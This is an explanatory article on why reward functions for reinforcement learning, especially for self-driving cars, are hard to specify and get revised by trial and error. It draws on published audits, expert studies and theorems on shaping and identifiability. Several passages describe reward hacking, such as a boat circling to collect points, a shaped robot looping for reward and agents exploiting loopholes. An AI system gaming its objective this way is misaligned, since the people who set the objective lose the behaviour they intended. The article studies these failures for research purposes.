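# Why engineers cannot fully specify a reward objective, and why objective design is iterative

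## What is a reward function, and how do engineers arrive at one?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a machine's behaviour. Engineers write one to define what counts as doing well for a robot, a vehicle or a program, and an algorithm then looks for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning built around reward functions, the algorithm tries actions and shifts towards the ones that brought more reward. Engineers in motion planning and control usually flip the sign and write a cost function, which their software tries to minimise. The design task is the same, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats reward and cost functions as equivalent.

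Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function is already given. Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on how to design a reward function when no ready measure of success exists. In practice, engineers write a reward function, train or plan with it, look at what the machine does, and change the function.

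### A car with four things to balance

Take a car that drives itself. Its *environment* is the situation it acts in: the possible states (its own position and speed, the other vehicles, the road, the signals) and how they change when the car steers, brakes or accelerates. A *policy* is the rule by which the car chooses an action in each state. Every step earns a reward, and the sum over a whole drive is the *return*:

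$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $R$ is the reward function. Many algorithms apply a discount, so a reward far in the future counts for less than the same reward now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The car has to balance safety, efficiency, comfort and the law, in the list that He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use as their example. None of these is a number yet. The engineer has to choose *features*, which are measured quantities such as the distance to the next car, and give each a weight. Driving researchers mostly add the weighted features up, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025):

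$$R = w_1 \cdot \text{progress} + w_2 \cdot \text{comfort} + w_3 \cdot \text{law} + w_4 \cdot \text{safety}$$

A real reward function involves more small decisions than its formula suggests. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), the efficiency term is the car's speed divided by the speed limit, times a weight. The comfort term stays at zero until the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) reaches 2 metres per second cubed, or the front wheels turn by 0.30 radians. Separate terms cover risk and collisions. Someone had to choose each threshold and weight, and the car would drive differently if they had chosen others.

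The literature has no standard versions of these terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the rewards of published driving systems into four groups and found a weakness in the common form of each. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses the same four groups and focuses on the safety term, on the grounds that earlier versions are too simple for real roads.

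| Objective | A common way to write it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A fixed penalty for any collision | A scrape at low speed costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed |
| Progress | Reward for speed or distance covered in each step | The car can earn reward while driving away from its destination |
| Comfort | A penalty for strong acceleration, jerk or hard braking | A penalty on hard braking can work against safety |
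| Traffic rules | Reward for keeping to the lane, a penalty for speeding | Most rewards include only the most basic rules |

The sum that the engineer writes is the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the function that would rank behaviour as the designer intends in every environment. Nobody has written down the true reward, and for driving it would be long. In addition to the four objectives above, Knox and colleagues list time on the road, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, road maintenance and the climate. They add that the right weights depend on whose interests count and can differ between regions with different driving cultures.

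People judge the trained car by another measure, a *task metric*, such as the share of drives that reach the destination. California's motor vehicle department requires developers to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. This figure is useful, but it covers only distance and the number of one kind of bad event. Knox and colleagues make the same criticism of miles per collision and miles per fatality.

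### Reward design as a search problem

If a trustworthy score for the finished behaviour did exist, choosing a reward would become a search. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set it out this way. Fix a learning agent, a space $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, and a score $F$ that grades the agent's whole history. Let $h_{r,E}$ be the history that results when the agent learns in environment $E$ with reward $r$. The optimal reward is then

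$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}} \left[ F(h_{r,E}) \right]$$

In words: choose the reward whose trained agent scores best, averaged over the environments, on what the designer cares about.

The best reward function for raising $F$ is not always $F$ itself, as Singh and colleagues found in an experiment. Their simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its score, $F$, went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the one that copied the score did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst carried a small penalty of its own. That penalty had to be about the right size, with performance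 peaking at 0.04. Some reward functions that made quenched thirst more attractive led the agent to drink enough but eat too little.

The result fits poorly with textbook advice. Sutton and Barto tell designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same rule in their standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Taken strictly, the rule means that the car should earn a point for a good arrival and nothing for following hints about how to get there.

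Engineers break the rule because such rewards are hard to learn from. An untrained policy that steers more or less at random will almost never reach its destination, so it will almost never receive a reward. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and were confident that 13 of them used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the middle of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in a footnote to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that even Sutton and Barto add a bonus for exploration to one of their algorithms.

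There is still a good reason for the advice. A hint about method is right only in the situations its author had in mind. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from someone who is driving erratically. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but the engineer has to know the true reward, or at least write it down separately, before adding the hints.

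The formula doesn't help with a real car because it requires a score $F$ for the whole of driving and the distribution of environments that the car will meet. The researchers in the grid experiment had both, and they could search every candidate reward function. An engineer at a car company has only a few partial metrics and some recorded traffic.

### The revision loop

He and Dragan describe what engineers do instead. Let $M$ be an environment and $w$ the weights of a reward function, so that choosing a reward means choosing $w$. Write $w^*$ for the true weights, which nobody has, and $\tilde{w}$ for the weights the engineer picks. For given weights and a given environment, the best-scoring run is

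$$\xi_{w,M} = \arg\max_{\xi} R_w(\xi; M)$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and $R_w(\xi; M)$ is its return. Before release the engineer can draw on a large set of *development environments*, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{devel}}$. This could be every scene in a driving log of several million miles, which is far too much to check scene by scene. After release the car runs in the *deployment environments*, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{deploy}}$, to which the engineer has no access during development. The work then goes like this:

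1. Choose a starting set $\mathcal{M}_0$ of environments that look representative.
2. Write weights $\tilde{w}_0$ whose best-scoring runs look right in all of them.
3. Go on testing until an environment $M'$ turns up in which the best-scoring run is wrong.
4. Add it to the set, so that $\mathcal{M}_1 = \mathcal{M}_0 \cup \{M'\}$, and write new weights $\tilde{w}_1$ for the larger set.

Then the engineer goes back to step 3 with the new weights. Round $i$ leaves a set $\mathcal{M}_i$ and weights $\tilde{w}_i$ written for it.

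Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car deducts 1 point for each second of waiting, 100 for crossing a solid line and 50 for a collision, with no discounting and all other terms ignored. The car drives well in the starting set, which contains only clear roads. Then, on a test drive, it comes up behind a broken-down lorry that will block the lane for ten minutes. Waiting would lose 600 points, going round the lorry 100 and driving into it 50, so the collision scores best. Abouelazm and colleagues warn of this failure, in which the penalty for standing still adds up until it exceeds the penalty for a crash.

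The engineer adds the lorry to the set and raises the collision penalty to 5,000, and the car now goes round the lorry. Later it meets a three-minute queue at some roadworks. The penalty for waiting is 180 and the penalty for crossing the line is still 100, so the car overtakes the whole queue on the wrong side of the road. Raising the line penalty to 300 fixes this, and the car still goes round the lorry. But when a queue lasts longer than five minutes, the penalty for waiting again exceeds the penalty for crossing the line. The engineer can raise the line penalty further, but at 600 the car would no longer go round the lorry. If a queue lasts as long as the breakdown did, no choice of the three weights is right for both cases, and the engineer has to add a feature that distinguishes a broken-down vehicle from a queue.

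The lorry and the queue are *edge cases*, environments (often rare) in which the current proxy reward produces unwanted behaviour. To catch these cases early, He and Dragan build software that searches for them and shows them to the designer. In the ordinary design process, the engineer finds them in testing, or the car encounters them after release.

A complete specification would be a single $\tilde{w}$ for which $\xi_{\tilde{w},M}$ is the wanted behaviour in every $M$ in $\mathcal{M}_{\text{deploy}}$. The weights need not equal $w^*$, since doubling all of them, for instance, changes no behaviour. The condition is hard to meet because it covers every environment, and after $i$ rounds the engineer knows only that $\tilde{w}_i$ works on those in $\mathcal{M}_i$. The car nevertheless optimises $\tilde{w}_i$ everywhere, as though it were the true reward. He and Dragan assume that some $w^*$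 gives the right behaviour in all environments, before and after release. They think a lucky engineer may reach a suitable reward before release, but that for many systems the revising never ends. The second claim is their description of practice, and they offer no count to support it.

A car can also misbehave under a good reward. The optimiser may be too weak to find the best-scoring run, or the model of the world may be wrong. For example, if simulated brakes grip better on wet leaves than real ones do, the run that scores best in simulation may end in a ditch on a real road. He and Dragan assume that the planner and the world model work, so any misbehaviour must come from the reward.

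In practice, engineers have to find out whether the reward function caused the bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the bad run with the return of the same run changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the bad run scores higher, the reward probably encouraged it. In the example, the crash scored −50 and the detour −100, so a better optimiser would only have found the crash more reliably. If the detour had scored higher, the engineer should have looked at the optimiser or the simulator first.

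### How common the loop is

Booth and colleagues asked 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning about the reward function they had designed most recently, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. The respondents came from the research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two American universities, and half had been working on a robotics task. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function. To evaluate the reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. The sample is small, and people who agree to fill in a survey on reward design may not be typical, but the result strongly suggests that practitioners usually revise a reward function after writing it, whereas textbooks treat it as fixed from the start.

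The same researchers also watched people at work, which avoids the weaknesses of self-report. They gave 30 experts, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a version of the food-and-water grid. All but two tried more than one reward function, and the average was 4.1. The study's rules made this slightly more likely, because each participant had to train at least three agents, though the experimenter told them they could train the same one three times.

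Knox and colleagues corresponded with the teams behind the driving papers in their review, and eight teams described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or swapped the features by hand until the car drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues later cite this as true of all the surveyed publications. That claim is too strong, because the review covered 19 papers and there is no such account for the other 11.

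There is less evidence about companies. Four of the driving review's five authors held posts at Bosch, the car-parts and engineering group, and from informal conversations with many researchers they suspect the habit is widespread well beyond driving. Neither that remark nor the survey describes a team revising the reward of a product on sale. In research, the loop is familiar enough to have a nickname. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which comes partly from the AI company Anthropic, describes the loop as proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward. It mentions that people jokingly call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

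Knox and colleagues object to much of this. They argue that the reward should state the problem, so an engineer who adjusts it until a particular algorithm does well is changing the problem to suit the solution. They accept trial and error when the engineer is tuning shaping rewards kept separate from the true reward, or when watching the machine has changed the engineer's mind about what good behaviour is. The lorry and queue examples fit the second case, or come close to it, because each revealed something the engineer cared about but had not written down.

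The survey suggests that engineers also make many revisions to help the agent learn. Thirteen of the 24 practitioners had changed their reward for this reason after learning stalled, and seven had changed it because the agent was exploiting a loophole. Respondents could choose both answers, and nobody asked them whether they had kept the changes meant to help learning separate from the statement of the task.

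## How good are the rewards that experts write?

Two studies found that experts often write reward functions with serious errors. In 2021 Knox and colleagues audited reward functions that researchers had published for self-driving cars. In 2023 Booth and colleagues gave 30 people a small task with a known right answer and checked the reward functions they wrote for it. The two studies used very different methods, but they are not fully independent because W. Bradley Knox, Peter Stone and Alessandro Allievi worked on both.

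### Rewards published for self-driving cars

The 19 papers in the audit were published between 2017 and 2020. Knox and colleagues picked ten for close study and wrote to their authors, because nine of the ten had left out part of the task's definition. The team could then estimate the return of a whole drive for all but one of the ten, in which a collision appeared to be impossible.

The simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return.

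One of the seven rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other teams also used. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that speeds up to 60 km/h, then leaves the lane and crashes halfway, gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points, while the parked car gets 0.

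A car trained on this reward will not necessarily crash, because completing the drive earns 1,003, so a car that can finish will do so. The error matters when the car can't drive safely, for example in severe weather. A sensible person would then stay at home, but the car still gets a higher return for setting off.

A reward function can also rank the outcomes correctly and still favor reckless driving. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a reward of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than the 0 for staying parked.

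The audit therefore includes a second calculation, which finds the accident rate at which driving and parking score the same. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. The *indifference point* is the $p$ that solves

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

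where each $G$ is the return of that kind of drive. If more trips succeed than this, the reward function favours driving.

Take the reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 to train a car to cross intersections. It deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a good crossing takes four seconds, which gives a return of 0.8. A crash halfway gives −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit gives −1. So

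$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835$$

which is about five good crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this reward function favours driving as long as the car covers more than 0.11 kilometres per collision.

Only two of the nine reward functions have an indifference point, a collision rate at which driving and parking score equally. Under the other seven, driving scores higher than parking at any collision rate. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the collision rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, the estimated increase in risk when a driver that age is over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest reward function, driving scores higher than parking until collisions reach about one per kilometre, some 2,000 times the rate for drunk teenagers.

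These estimates are rough, but their limitations could not plausibly account for a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the speeds and route lengths, and the human figures include only collisions reported to the police. One of the seven papers that failed the parking test was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, usually with a factor of 0.99 per step. Knox and colleagues regard the discount as an aid to the learning algorithm, not part of the task definition, which is the usual view for tasks that end. Including it would not fix the rewards. With steps of a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.99 cuts a reward to a tenth of its value within 23 seconds, so a crash a minute away has almost no effect on the return at the start of the drive.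 For the intersection, discounting every step at 0.99 raises the indifference point only from about five good crossings per crash to nearly seven.

A designer might keep the collision penalty low because a car that has just begun to learn crashes all the time, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, the car will learn to stay parked and never get any practice. By the same arithmetic as before, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10 to demand even the drunk teenager's standard of safety.

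Knox and colleagues accept that this is a real problem for learning, but they argue that it should not change how the task is defined. The size of penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it currently drives, but the harm of a crash does not. They suggest starting from a better policy, or keeping the true penalty fixed and adding a temporary term that offsets part of it and shrinks to zero as the car improves. This seems right in principle, but they had not tried it on a driving task and list a demonstration as future work.

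Both tests belong to a list of eight *sanity checks* that a designer can run on a reward function. According to Knox and colleagues, a reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to ask | Result or example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the function reward a way of driving, with no argument that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
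| 2. Order of preference | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | At what accident rate do driving and parking score the same? | None of 9 is stricter than a drunk teenager's rate |
| 4. Loopholes | Does the trained car have a bad habit that raises its return? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track when another line was faster |
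| 5. Missing attributes | Is there an outcome people care about that the function ignores? | Without a term for comfort, violent acceleration costs nothing |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | A collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer tune the function to help an algorithm learn? | All 8 teams that described their process had used trial and error |
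| 8. Incomplete description | Does the write-up omit the reward, the discount, the step length or the conditions that end a run? | 9 of 10 papers omitted something |

Trial and error may explain the absence of catastrophic loopholes. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers who tune a reward by watching the car would notice such a loophole and remove it. The parking test catches errors that watching can miss, because a car that has learned to drive well in the simulator never has to choose between crashing and staying parked.

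Correcting the errors is harder than finding them. If progress towards the destination is defined as the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes. They also sketch a reward function in money, which would put all the attributes in one unit and remove the need for weights. Some of the prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. They don't claim to have a finished reward function for driving.

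### Thirty experts and a four-number reward

Nobody can compare a driving reward with the true one. Booth and colleagues wanted a task that allowed this comparison, so they adapted Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water grid from the earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues. As before, the score is the number of steps without hunger, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. In this version, a run lasts 200 steps and walls block some moves. Eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking quenches thirst, which then returns with a 10% probability at each step.

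A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The list [0, 0, 1, 1] copies the score.

The 30 participants came from four American universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were doctoral students, five were research master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. In their hour they could change the learning algorithm and its settings as well as the reward function, and they submitted the best combination. The reward function was supposed to work wherever the food and water were. Participants received $40, and the ten with the best agents received another $10.

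To grade each reward function, the researchers computed the best policy for it and compared that policy's score with the highest possible score. They used value iteration, a planning method that finds near-optimal behaviour from full knowledge of the grid, so a low grade could not be due to a poor learner. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 passed, and the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

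Participant 23 submitted a reward function that gives the agent −0.05 when it is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only one of these, and 1.0 when it is neither. This ranking looks sensible, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step without ever eating, because it is hungry but not thirsty.

The alternative is to go back and forth. Suppose the food is $k$ steps from the water. The agent walks to the food at 0.5 a step, eats for about ten steps at 1.0 before thirst returns, and walks back hungry and thirsty at −0.05 a step. Ignoring the drink itself, the average reward per step is

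$$\frac{0.5k + 10 - 0.05k}{2k + 10}$$

When food and water are three steps apart, the shortest distance in this participant's grid, the average comes to 0.71, so eating is better than only drinking. At nine steps, the longest distance, it is 0.50, no better than drinking for ever. Both figures are too high, because the agent can also become thirsty on the way to the food, which happens on about 61% of nine-step walks. If the agent turns back whenever it becomes thirsty, the averages drop to roughly 0.65 and 0.4. This arithmetic is approximate, but Booth and colleagues confirm with their own computation that when the corners are far apart, the best policy under this reward becomes staying hungry and not thirsty.

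The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and the notes suggest where such errors come from. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. A learning algorithm adds up these numbers over a whole run, so a mediocre condition that the agent can stay in indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one it reaches occasionally. Only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them, Participant 23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea because the agent would stay at the water, but still included one in the submitted reward function.

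The participants did not need to take these risks. Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

These results come from one toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. A professional team would have far more than an hour, and colleagues to check the work, but it would rarely have only four numbers to choose and an exact score to aim for. The study is good evidence that people who know reinforcement learning make this mistake easily, but the 53% is not an estimate of the error rate in industry.

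### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward function that works only with the algorithm its designer happened to use. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data closely and predicts new data badly. Let $D$ be the full range of algorithms, settings and tasks on which a reward function might be used, and let $D_1$ be the part on which the designer tried it. Write $F(r, D)$ for the average task score of agents trained with reward $r$ across $D$. Then $r_1$ is overfitted to $D_1$ if there is another reward function $r_2$ such that

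$$F(r_1, D_1) > F(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad F(r_1, D) < F(r_2, D)$$

To see how much the choice of settings matters, the researchers took 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, excluding those that obviously encouraged the agent to stay at the water. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and repeated the training and ranking.

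They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Setting changed | Values compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

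A tau of 0.12 means that, for two reward functions picked at random, the two rankings agree on which is better about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The differences can be large. Over 1,000 further trials, agents using the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] avoided hunger for about 12,600 steps on average with a discount factor of 0.99, and for about 94,300 with 0.8.

The low correlations probably overstate the problem. The discount factor helps define the agent's objective, so changing it can change which policy is best, and the same four numbers then define a different task. Changing the learning rate has no such effect, so that row is cleaner evidence. Chance also affected the correlations, because each reward function was tested with only ten agents. When the researchers retested the top candidates 1,000 times each, the reward function that had come first at a discount factor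 of 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did at least as well at 0.8 and 0.5 as the functions that had come first there. It therefore worked well with all three discount factors, but it did much worse than the best alternative when the learning rate went up to 0.25.

Switching to a different algorithm can matter even more. The researchers tested 107 of the participants' reward functions with four algorithms, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, though most of these values could not be distinguished from zero. Agents trained on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] with DDQN avoided hunger for about 139,000 steps in 30 repeated trials, compared with about 15,000 for agents trained with A2C.

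The researchers tested whether the participants themselves had overfitted. They used three standard algorithms to train agents on each participant's final reward function and on the ones the participant had tried and dropped. They counted a participant as having overfitted if any dropped reward function beat the final one by a clear margin with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants had overfitted, excluding those who tried only one reward function or whose final choice failed even the easy layout. Participant 20, for example, dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

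That test is lenient, since for a participant who had dropped three reward functions, there were nine chances to find a better one. It also leaves out the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. In an appendix, Booth and colleagues report a stricter version that averages over the three algorithms before comparing, and by that measure 11 of 24 participants had overfitted. A fair estimate is that about half of the participants overfitted.

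Overfitting a reward function to one algorithm makes it unfair to compare that algorithm with another. It also means that an engineer who replaces the algorithm, or trains the final version for longer than any trial version, needs to test the unchanged reward function again. Knox and colleagues suspect that this longer final training is common. Booth and colleagues advise writing two functions, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn.

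### Shaping that cannot mislead

The advice to write two functions assumes that the helpful one does no harm, but ordinary shaping often does. Imagine a robot five cells from its goal on a grid. To guide it there, its designer gives it 1 point for every step that brings it closer and nothing for any other step. If it goes straight to the goal, it earns 5 points and the run ends. If it walks in a small circle instead, each lap has two steps toward the goal and two away from it, and earns 2 points. After three laps the robot has 6 points, and it can earn more by continuing to circle than by ever reaching the goal.

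Knox and colleagues describe circling as a common loophole. It works in this example because the robot gains points for approaching and loses none for retreating. If the robot lost 1 point for each step away, a lap would earn it zero points in total.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. For the robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. When the machine moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus

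$$B(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem says that adding this bonus leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was.

The proof comes down to adding up the bonuses. Over a run of $T$ steps, with discounting, they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

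The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the total, with a plus sign when the machine enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states (a telescoping sum). If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. With no discounting, the robot five cells away collects a total bonus of 5 whatever route it takes to the goal.

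Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a bonus may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task, but there is no general guarantee that it will.

Even adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change how policies rank, because the constant adds up to more in a longer run. The ranking stays the same if all runs have the same length, as in Hungry Thirsty, where every run lasts 200 steps. Driving runs usually vary in length, which is why the penalty for waiting made a crash the best-scoring choice behind the broken-down lorry.

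Participant 23 could have used the theorem to reward drinking safely. Suppose the reward starts as [0, 0, 1, 1] and the potential is 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.5 when it quenches its thirst and loses 0.5 when it becomes thirsty again. It earns no further bonus for standing at the water. The study's four-number format did not permit this because it attached rewards to conditions rather than to changes between them.

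Knox warns that designers often overlook the theorem's assumptions. One is that the potential is zero at the end of a run. Suppose the potential is minus a robot's distance to the goal, and it isn't set to zero when the run stops at a time limit. Then the term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish, and the robot gets extra credit for being near the goal when time runs out, even if it would never have arrived. Another assumption is that the learner can store a separate value for every state, as in a small grid. A neural network can't do this for every possible state of a road full of traffic. The best policy is still the same, but the bonus may affect which policy the network learns.

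Few designers seem to use the method. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaped rewards. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that it was safe, and only two acknowledged the shaping.

Adding a potential-based bonus would not have fixed the results on the parking test. The theorem guarantees that such a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even when the original reward is wrong. In the CARLA reward, the bonus would have changed the returns of the crash and the parked car by the same amount, so the crash would still have scored about 501 points higher.

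## Why can a reward pass every test and still fail in a new environment?

Many reward functions can produce the same behaviour in the development environments but different behaviour elsewhere, so the tests leave the reward *underdetermined*. Good results rule out some reward functions, but they don't show which of the remaining ones matches what the designer wants. More testing in the same environments doesn't help, because all the remaining functions pass.

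*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways a reward that passed every test can fail after release. The new environment may contain something that was missing from the tests, or two measurements that always agreed in the tests may disagree there.

### A terrain missing from the tests

Imagine a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects it to meet grass and dirt, but after release it comes to a patch of lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and each step on lava adds a further $w_L$ points. The straight path takes 5 steps, 2 of them on lava, while the detour takes 9 steps and avoids the lava. The returns are

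$$G_{\text{straight}} = -5 + 2w_L, \qquad G_{\text{detour}} = -9$$

| Lava weight $w_L$ | Straight path | Detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −9 | Crosses the lava |
| −2 | −9 | −9 | Either |
| −50 | −105 | −9 | Takes the detour |

A designer who never thought about lava has in effect given it a weight of 0. On a test map without lava, every path has zero lava steps, so weights of 0 and −50 give each path the same return. Even if the robot behaved perfectly on a thousand such maps, the designer would have no evidence about which weight is right.

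A feature can also be present in the tests and never affect the result. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of software that buys flights. Its designer likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first her reward function counts only the price, and the software picks a $6 flight with a stopover instead of the $7 nonstop flight she would prefer. She adds a $5 penalty for each stopover, the software picks the right flight, and she thinks the job is done. Because the software never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she does not notice that she has left out the $3 penalty for flying overnight. The software will choose an overnight flight even if it is only $1 cheaper than an equally good daytime one.

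### Two sensors that agree until release

Suppose the robot has two sensors, A and B, and each reads 1 when it detects the target and 0 otherwise. The reward for entering a cell is $w_A x_A + w_B x_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the readings. In the tests, both sensors are always right, so $x_A = x_B$ and only the sum of the two weights matters. The weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all give 10 points for the target and 0 for any other cell.

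After release, the robot encounters lava, which reads 0 on sensor A and 1 on sensor B. Under the three pairs of weights, the lava is worth 0, 10 and 5 points. If the designer chose (0, 10), lava is worth as much as the target, so the robot goes to whichever is closer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this as a simple model of reward hacking. They compare it to a boat-racing game. Collecting points in the game usually goes along with winning, but the boat finds a place where it can collect points by going in circles.

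### What more varied environments can settle

Most of the mathematics on this problem comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which software tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The results also apply to testing. An engineer who approves a robot's behaviour has learned that it is best, or nearly best, under the true reward, and inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same information about an expert's behaviour.

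*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour in one environment cannot determine the reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the behaviour observed. Rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. Two substantively different rewards may also favour the same behaviour in that environment, as with the two lava weights. Rescaling is harmless, but substantively different rewards can favour different behaviour when the environment changes.

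The new environment doesn't have to contain anything as exotic as lava. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that a change in the probabilities of familiar outcomes can be enough. Suppose a simulated car that brakes on a wet road stops 90% of the time and skids 10% of the time. One reward function gives 0 for stopping and −10 for skidding, and another gives −2 for stopping and +8 for skidding. Braking is worth the same on average under both:

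$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -1, \qquad 0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 8 = -1$$

An engineer could not tell the two reward functions apart by watching the best policy in the simulator, however long they watched. But if the real car skids half the time, braking is worth −5 under the first function and +3 under the second.

The theorem generalises this example. For any true reward, and any average values we pick for the actions whose outcome probabilities change after release, there is another reward function that has those values and fits the training environment equally well. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward learned from this kind of evidence comes with no guarantee in the new environment.

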